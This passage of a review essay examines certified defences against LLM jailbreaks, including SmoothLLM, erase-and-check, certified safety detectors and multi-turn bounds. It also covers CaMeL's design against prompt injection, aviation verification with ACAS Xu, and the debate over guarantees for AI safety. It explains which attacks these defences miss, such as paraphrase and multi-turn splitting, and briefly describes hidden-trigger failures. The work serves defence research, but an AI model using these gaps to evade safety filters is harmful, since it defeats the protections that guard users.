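To calculate α, the probability that one altered copy of a prompt resists the attack, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. Their prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the characters means 16 edits, about 9 of them in the suffix on average. If k is 8, α is about 0.78, and the probability that a majority of 11 copies resist is about 0.98. If k is 10, α is about 0.39 and that probability is about 0.22.

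But the attacker chooses the suffix, and therefore k. An image certificate covers every change up to a given size, while this formula covers only fragile attacks, and a defender can't tell from the prompt whether an attack is fragile.

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attack success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but did not drop to zero at any particular k. They therefore assume only that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k suffix characters have changed. In a worked example, they fit a curve to attacks on Llama 2, find that the success rate falls below 5% at k = 6, and conclude that 10 copies are typically enough for a 95% guarantee.

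This fits the data better, but ε still comes from known attacks, and a new attack may not follow the curve. A certificate is meant to remove that dependence on known attacks. The curve also averages over many prompts, whereas the theorem requires ε to hold for the specific suffix the defender faces.

SmoothLLM also runs the model N times for each prompt and garbles harmless prompts. When it used 20 copies and changed 5% of the characters, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that answers the original prompt when the vote comes out safe avoided the loss on a different test, but the formula doesn't apply to that variant.

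### Erasing tokens

Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check method gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how fragile the attack is. Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of up to d tokens to a harmful request. The defender runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, the defender also rejects the attacked prompt, whatever the suffix contains.

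Certified accuracy is then at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on bare harmful requests. With Llama 2 as the filter, this was 92% on 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A small classifier trained for the job reached 100% on 120 of them. False alarms matter just as much, since a filter that flagged everything would also score 100%. Each extra version of a prompt that the filter checks adds another chance of a false alarm. With d = 20, the Llama 2 filter still passed 97% of safe prompts.

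The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. A suffix of up to d tokens takes d extra checks, and a block of up to d tokens inserted anywhere in a prompt of n tokens takes about n × d. If the attacker can scatter up to d tokens through the prompt, the number of checks grows like n^d. A 40-token prompt has about 4.6 million versions with up to six tokens removed. Even with the small classifier and a data-centre GPU, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per prompt for two scattered tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six.

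Erase-and-check gives a sound and unusually simple guarantee against added text. The guarantee does not hold when the attacker rewords the request, because erasing tokens then no longer recovers the original. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts on six open models. On average, 13.33% succeeded with no defence, 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 13.16% with erase-and-check. Erasing 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt made no difference.

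These averages hide differences between the models, since four of the six refused every prompt without any defence. Small differences in the results are also weak evidence. Erase-and-check only blocks prompts, so it should not make attacks more successful, yet one model went from no successes to 11% with it in place, probably because of randomness in the replies or the judging. Neither defence helped consistently, as one would expect for prompts outside their assumptions.

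### What a radius of two tokens covers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied robustness using both stronger attacks and proofs. Their attacks used 50 AdvBench requests and allowed 20 added tokens. Many defences looked strong against an attacker who had no access to them. On Llama 3 8B, a defence that adds a safety reminder to the prompt held in 98% of cases against their new attack, but in none when the attacker could target the whole defended system.

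In tests of four deterministic defences on three models, robustness fell to 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations and to 2% in the other. Stronger attacks had already broken most uncertified image defences in the same way.

Three randomized defences, including SmoothLLM, had a measured robustness of between 62% and 88%. Chen and colleagues expect the true robustness to be low, because an attacker who can freely choose twenty tokens can change what a request means. They think randomness merely makes attacks harder to find. Their measure of success is also crude, because it checks replies for a fixed list of refusal phrases.

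The proofs apply to a safety detector, which is a language model instructed to label prompts. Random tokens are replaced in copies of a prompt, the model tries to restore each copy, and the detector labels the result. The detector's score is the share of copies it labels harmful, and it flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold τ. The certified radius is the number of tokens an attacker can substitute without pushing the score below τ.

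When noise replaced each token with probability 0.1, the certified radius averaged 2.02 tokens for a GPT-4o detector and 1.54 for a Llama 3 8B detector. Chen and colleagues also tested a suffix setting, in which they fixed the first ten tokens, added padding at the end and certified against substitutions in the rest. There the Llama 3 detector reached a radius of 6.41 at a replacement probability of 0.25. This radius applies to substitutions in the padded text, so it doesn't mean that the detector withstands every six-token suffix.

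These radii depend on an extremely low threshold, τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which means the detector flags a prompt if at least 46 in a million noisy copies look harmful. The reason can be seen in a version that masks each token with probability β instead of replacing tokens. If an attacker changes d tokens, noisy copies of the original and altered prompts can match only when all d changed tokens are masked, which has probability β^d. In the worst case the detector misses all the copies that don't match, so the proof can't guarantee that more than a fraction β^d of the altered prompt's copies will look harmful. With β = 0.1 and d = 2, that fraction is 0.01, so a radius of 2 can't be certified at any higher threshold. In the six configurations that Chen and colleagues checked, raising τ to 0.1 cut the average radius to zero.

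By the same arithmetic, the suffix radius under masking cannot exceed 7 tokens at β = 0.25. The reported average of 6.57 is close to that limit, so it mostly reflects the chosen noise and threshold. To run as certified, the detector would also have to examine tens of thousands of noisy copies of every prompt, because about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful at the threshold. Chen and colleagues chose τ by testing harmless prompts from one benchmark, and they acknowledge that this does not give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

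Better mathematics would not increase the radius much on requests this short. For each request, Chen and colleagues counted the fewest tokens whose removal would eliminate the harmful meaning. The largest radius within which the request stays harmful is one less than that count, or 2.12 on average. A detector with a larger radius would have to keep flagging some requests that had become harmless, much as the MNIST classifier kept its label for digits that people read differently.

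Two token changes are still very few compared with a paraphrase, which can change most of the tokens in a fifteen-word request. The certificate also doesn't cover insertions or deletions. Adding one word at the start shifts every later token, so almost every position counts as changed even though the meaning is the same.

### Larger claims from 2026

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report a much larger average radius of 14.6 tokens for Llama 3 8B. They hide a random part of the user's text, fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from what remains, and take a vote on whether it refuses. The claimed certificate covers substitutions anywhere in the user's text, with the surrounding template fixed. The model sees 70% of the user's tokens at the setting that gives the 14.6-token radius.

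The proof doesn't support this number. The theorem requires the leading answer's margin over the runner-up to exceed 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the probability that a random sample leaves out every changed token, but its proof derives a threshold of 2(1 − ρ). With 70% of tokens visible and a single token changed, ρ is 0.3, so the margin would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible because no margin can exceed 1.

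A classifier that refuses unless its input contains one trigger word shows why the stricter condition is the right one. Before the attack, it refuses on every sample. After the attacker swaps one token for the trigger, the word appears in 70% of samples and the vote flips, so the certified radius at this setting is zero. If the model received only 10% of the tokens, the proof could certify at most six substitutions, but Cheng and colleagues report that accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, then drops to 34%, compared with 68% when the model receives most of the text. Their method may still work well in practice, since it cut the success rate of one attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this empirical result doesn't guarantee robustness to other attacks.

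*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) deals with whole conversations. This is an important gap to fill, because when Pratap and colleagues split requests over four turns, an average of 42% of conversations led to a jailbreak despite a monitor, and all six models were affected.

If a model stays safe through each turn with probability at least p, it stays safe through k turns with probability at least p^k, so a bound of 0.95 per turn guarantees only 0.60 over ten turns. Liu and colleagues improve on this by grouping conversations into clusters and computing separate bounds for turns that stay in a cluster and turns that move to another. For GPT-4o, they report a probability of staying safe of at least 0.55 over five turns and 0.32 over ten, compared with 0.44 and 0.20 from simple multiplication.

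But these bounds cover only an attacker who makes at most five character edits to a reference message at each turn. Liu and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover a person who writes new messages to steer a conversation gradually towards a harmful subject. The theorem also requires the worst-case safety of each cluster, over all its conversations and all permitted messages, but they estimate this from 100 samples per cluster. Sampling shows how a model behaves on average and can easily miss a rare message that breaks it.

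GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations under a steering attack, well above the bound of 0.55. This result is consistent with the bound but does not prove it. Even if the bound is valid, it would allow a jailbreak in almost half of all five-turn conversations.

### Verifying the network itself

Bound propagation avoids sampling and could in principle prove properties of a model's own next token, but it is hard to apply to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input and divide by a sum of exponentials, so linear bounds on them are often loose, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer. The verifier must also enclose all permitted substitute tokens in a continuous region, which includes many points that correspond to no token.

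Researchers have bounded early attention layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but these bounds do not extend to the model's output. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the vision transformers that α,β-CROWN struggled to verify in the 2026 competition. A proof about one token would also fall far short of a proof about a whole reply, because each token the model generates is added to its input.

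A verifier that treats the model as a black box, submitting strings and reading the replies, must try every string to prove that the model is safe on all prompts. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a safe model from one that behaves identically except for a harmful reply to a single untested string. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, and each further token multiplies the number by 50,257. A billion random queries would find a single harmful string among these 20-token strings with a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁵.

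This argument does not apply to erase-and-check, because it recovers a request that the filter can already recognise. Nor does it apply to smoothing, which certifies an average over many noisy copies that one bad string can hardly affect. A verifier that analyses the weights also avoids the problem, but that kind of verification is NP-hard, as Katz and colleagues proved for far smaller networks.

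## Industrial use and the views of researchers

The best practical case for proofs about neural networks comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether and how sharply to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

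Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network then scores five options (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system advises the one with the lowest score. Developers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argued that simulation can't rule out bad advice between the tested points.

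"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports attempts to prove ten properties of neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another forbids the answer "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and the proof succeeded for all 42 networks checked. A property about distant intruders took about 50 hours to prove on a single network, and a few checks never finished.

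After 11 hours, the verifier also found an input for which one network broke a rule about what to advise when the vertical separation is large. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It was false for 35 networks, but the property needed correcting rather than the networks. Katz and colleagues report that the violations were later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

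These checks are now a standard benchmark. Ladner and colleagues describe 186 of them in the 2026 competition, each with a 116-second time limit.

ACAS Xu suits verification because it has only five inputs, few enough for a verifier to split the input space into small boxes. The inputs also have physical meanings, so an engineer can write "near and approaching from the left" as a range of distances and angles. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) uses air traffic collision avoidance as its example of a domain where people can specify global properties, and says this is harder when individual inputs, such as pixels, mean nothing by themselves. An ACAS Xu proof covers every encounter in a region of the sky, whereas an image certificate covers small changes to one picture.

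ACAS Xu is strong evidence for neural network verification but rather weak evidence for certified defences against attackers. The properties describe correct advice, so nobody had to guess how far an adversary might move an input. The proofs cover only single pieces of advice. Proving that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision would require a model of how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues also acknowledge that rounding kept their original verifier from guaranteeing soundness.

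### Standards and tools

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried these methods on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. EASA's summary of their 2023 report, *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance*, concludes that formal methods can help to show a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of the agency's certification objectives. It also lists scalability as an open problem and recommends no particular tool.

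Collins Aerospace turned the bearing example into a competition benchmark, which illustrates what an industrial specification looks like. The networks take 400 to 800 values from a series of sensor measurements as input. Some properties limit how much the estimate can change when between 2 and 16 of those values vary by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to move in a consistent direction when readings shift, or to stay within an expected range when the inputs stay within theirs. The output in EASA's demonstration supports maintenance on the ground, where a mistake is less immediately dangerous than in flight. EASA lists three use cases for a follow-up project: drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and visual maintenance inspection.

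The ISO/IEC document gives guidance for any industry. Under this guidance, developers define the domain in which a network will operate, state a requirement mathematically and choose a method to check it. The guidance covers a system's whole life, including monitoring after deployment, and presents formal methods as a complement to statistical testing.

The aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is still unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, has worked on it since 2019. When the draft went out for comment in August 2025, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents due in mid-2027. The regulations are also unfinished. *EASA Prepares for More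 AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and had yet to respond to the public comments. A planned second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

MathWorks added an interface to the research verifier α,β-CROWN in the 2026a release of MATLAB, its engineering software, so engineers can use the verifier without having read a paper on bound propagation. MathWorks' tutorial *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to check the same distant-intruder property that took Katz and colleagues 50 hours.

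The worked example, the guidance document and the maintenance demonstration show that industry takes verification seriously for small networks with clear specifications. But none of them describes a regulator approving a flight-critical network because of a proof about it, and they provide very little evidence about norm-based certificates for large image classifiers.

### From 2017 to CaMeL

Early expectations were higher. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a 2017 post on the security blog cleverhans, argued that security needs guarantees about unusual inputs and said that "so far we only know how to test". It predicted that defences would soon become too good for testing to expose their flaws, and that a guarantee would "almost certainly be grounded in formal verification".

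In a March 2019 post, Google DeepMind, then called DeepMind, set out a research programme with three lines of work: searching for inputs that make a model violate a specification, training models to satisfy specifications, and proving that they do (DeepMind, 2019). DeepMind acknowledged in the post that formal verification did not scale easily to modern networks. Pushmeet Kohli, one of the researchers behind the programme, explained the motive in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A single mistake by a future autonomous system could have very large consequences, he said, so even a small probability of failure might be unacceptable. According to an abstract from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a talk on work with DeepMind's "Robust and Verified AI team" would include proofs about networks that had previously been out of reach.

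People who worried about more advanced AI objected almost at once. *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, a 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, compared the problem to traffic lights. Mistakes with traffic lights can also be very harmful, but someone can probably write down the safety rules they must obey, whereas nobody can formally specify everything people want from a powerful AI system. Kohli had named learning specifications as a key research area, so the two sides agreed that there was a gap. The newsletter's author thought this gap made the problem different in kind from earlier ones and suspected that Kohli did not think so.

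DeepMind's later safety work focuses on methods other than verification. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long statement of its strategy, concentrates on human oversight assisted by AI, robust training, monitoring, access controls and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network). The publications alone can't show why the focus changed. Verification may have failed, the people working on it may have moved on, or language models may have raised more urgent problems.

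Its work also still includes provable guarantees. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, introduced CaMeL, which protects AI agents (language models that can use tools such as email) against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

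Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and an attacker has edited the meeting notes. CaMeL deals with the request as follows:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. A second language model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It has no access to tools.
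3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a security policy, for instance that a document may go only to people who already have access to it.

The edited notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw them. They can still supply a false address, but the policy can block the email. This guarantee holds even if the second model is completely fooled, so nobody has to prove anything about that model's weights. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test suite for such agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

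The guarantee depends on someone writing good policies, and it may not stop an attacker who only wants a misleading summary of the notes. But it covers text of any length and wording, whereas the best certificates for language-model filters cover a few changed tokens. For agents, proving properties of the software around the network looks more promising than proving properties of the network itself, at least when the harm is a forbidden action rather than forbidden text.

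### The dispute over ℓp certificates

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, give the fullest defence of the field. They concede at the start that the practical impact of the research is unclear, that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway, and that certified defences "are not widely adopted". They also accept that the usual threat model is unrealistic, since real attackers need not respect a norm, but many of them can't control every pixel as the model allows.

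They argue that ℓp robustness is a minimum requirement, because a model whose answer changes when the pixels change imperceptibly is not fit for a security-critical job. Nobody can formalise what it means for two pictures to look alike, so they use a small norm ball, within which everyone can agree that the label should stay the same. Certification ends the cycle of attack and defence within that ball. They add that robustness to such changes helps with other kinds of change, and that robust models tend to rely on features that people would recognise as relevant.

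The minimum-requirement argument works for small radii but fails once the ball includes pictures with a different true label, as happened with the MNIST digits. It also supports robustness more directly than it supports proving it, so someone who accepts the requirement could still prefer adversarial training.

Mangal and colleagues answer that accuracy, robustness and certifiability need not conflict. If pictures with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, some classifier labels them all correctly and keeps each label fixed within a distance of ε. They favour networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outputs can change with the input. If the top class leads by a margin m, and an input change of length 1 can reduce that lead by at most L, the label can't change within a distance of m/L. The verifier needs to run the network only once to find m.

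The argument shows that a good classifier exists, but training on a finite set of pictures may not find it, and the certified CIFAR-10 networks are still far from it. Cullen and colleagues observe that Lipschitz methods can be ten times as fast as randomized smoothing but support fewer architectures and often give smaller certificates.

Cullen and colleagues, the sharpest critics, warn that in practice certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". A company may drop its other protections when it sees the word "guaranteed", although the guarantee doesn't cover rotations, stolen models or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training. A certificate also doesn't reveal whether the input has already been attacked, as the problem of certified wrong labels shows. Practitioners have no clear criteria for choosing between certification schemes.

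The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label can't change if the attacker stays within the certified limit, and Mangal and colleagues accept that the limit doesn't describe most real attackers. They still disagree about whether a guarantee inside an artificial limit is worth having. That depends on the application, since a norm bound may describe sensor error fairly well but is a poor description of a criminal's printed attack. Cullen and colleagues call for research that starts from applications.

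Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who have broken many published defences, are pessimistic about the field's progress but do not dismiss certification. In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compared the field with cryptography, where researchers took less than six years to arrive at AES, a cipher he called "basically perfect". After more than six years, researchers on adversarial examples were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. Yet certified robustness on ImageNet surprised him more than any other result. He and Tramèr contributed to that progress with the diffusion-based defence of the same year.

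Four years later, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2026) took a gloomier view in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, writing that even "toy" problems such as ℓp robustness "remain largely unsolved to this day". They attribute certified defences for classifiers to explicit limits on the attacker. Attacks on language models have no such limits, and harm has no formal definition, so the four researchers see "little hope" of defences with principled foundations. Researchers also can't measure progress well, because people still find better attacks by hand than automated searches do.

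They also set out three opposing views. The first is that the field may look stuck only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. The second is that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than classifying images, since some outputs are wrong in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. The third is that layers of filters and monitoring may reduce the risk enough in practice. They accept that layered defences protect users but worry that outsiders can't properly test complex systems whose details are secret.

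Their recommendation is surprisingly favourable to certification research. They want papers to state whether they aim at real-world security or scientific understanding, and for the latter they recommend formal, well-defined subproblems, citing ℓp robustness as the example to follow. On this view, certificates can be worthwhile science without protecting any product. CaMeL, which Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote, also qualifies their pessimism, since it gets a principled guarantee by restricting what a system may do rather than what a model may write.

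### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some safety researchers want much broader guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of giving an absolute guarantee.

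An ℓp certificate needs almost none of what Guaranteed Safe AI requires. It specifies only that the label stays the same within a ball around one input. This is easy to state, but it leaves out what happens when a system acts on the label. Guaranteed Safe AI covers those consequences. The ACAS Xu properties lie between the two. They describe real encounters between aircraft, but verifying them doesn't prove where the aircraft end up.

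The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple designed. Under the plan, AI systems would help people write world models and proofs, and a "gatekeeper" would check another AI's proposed actions in fields such as energy grids before anyone relied on them.

Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and a model of anything as complicated as a human body or a society is only an approximation, so even the strongest proof can be wrong about the world. Good models also need detailed data about initial conditions, which often nobody can collect. A user can check a proof about software on any computer, but can't easily check that a physical machine still matches the design the proof covers.

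Supporters reply that every safety case relies on some model of the world, and that theirs would at least be written down for others to inspect. The model can include its own uncertainty, and a system can switch to a simple, safe mode when observations stop fitting the model. They also expect AI to greatly reduce the effort involved, which seems reasonable given how quickly vibecheck was developed.

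These replies are convincing for power grids, factories and software, where engineers already use mathematical models and know what counts as failure. They are much weaker for a general-purpose assistant. Easier proofs don't help when nobody can say what to prove, and a model of everything an assistant's advice might cause is far beyond anything engineers now build.

### Rare failures without proofs

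Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have usually treated verification as one option among several. In *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance* (2018), Paul Christiano discussed it alongside adversarial training and interpretability. He was concerned with systems that perform well on average but fail catastrophically on rare inputs, so the aim was acceptable behaviour on every input, a weaker demand than optimal behaviour on each one.

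Each approach has a different weakness. Adversarial training requires someone to find the bad input first. For example, a model that misbehaves only when shown the factors of some enormous number would pass every test, because nobody can compute those factors. Interpretability might reveal the mechanism that responds to them, if researchers understand enough of the network. Verification would cover the input without anyone having to find it, but it needs a formal definition of catastrophic behavior and a method that scales.

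The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has since looked for a method between testing and proof. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small transformers produce a particular token when the true probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their methods could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these rare outputs even once.

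They compared two strategies. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely, then corrects for having favoured them. Activation extrapolation fits a simple statistical model to the network's internal values and calculates how often they would produce the token, without finding an input that does. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. That is slightly disappointing for the larger aim, because importance sampling, like adversarial training, depends on finding bad inputs.

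Developers could still use such an estimate in training to reduce the estimated probability of a failure they have never observed. But the estimate is not sound. If the statistical model misses an important mechanism, the estimate can be far too low, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the error.
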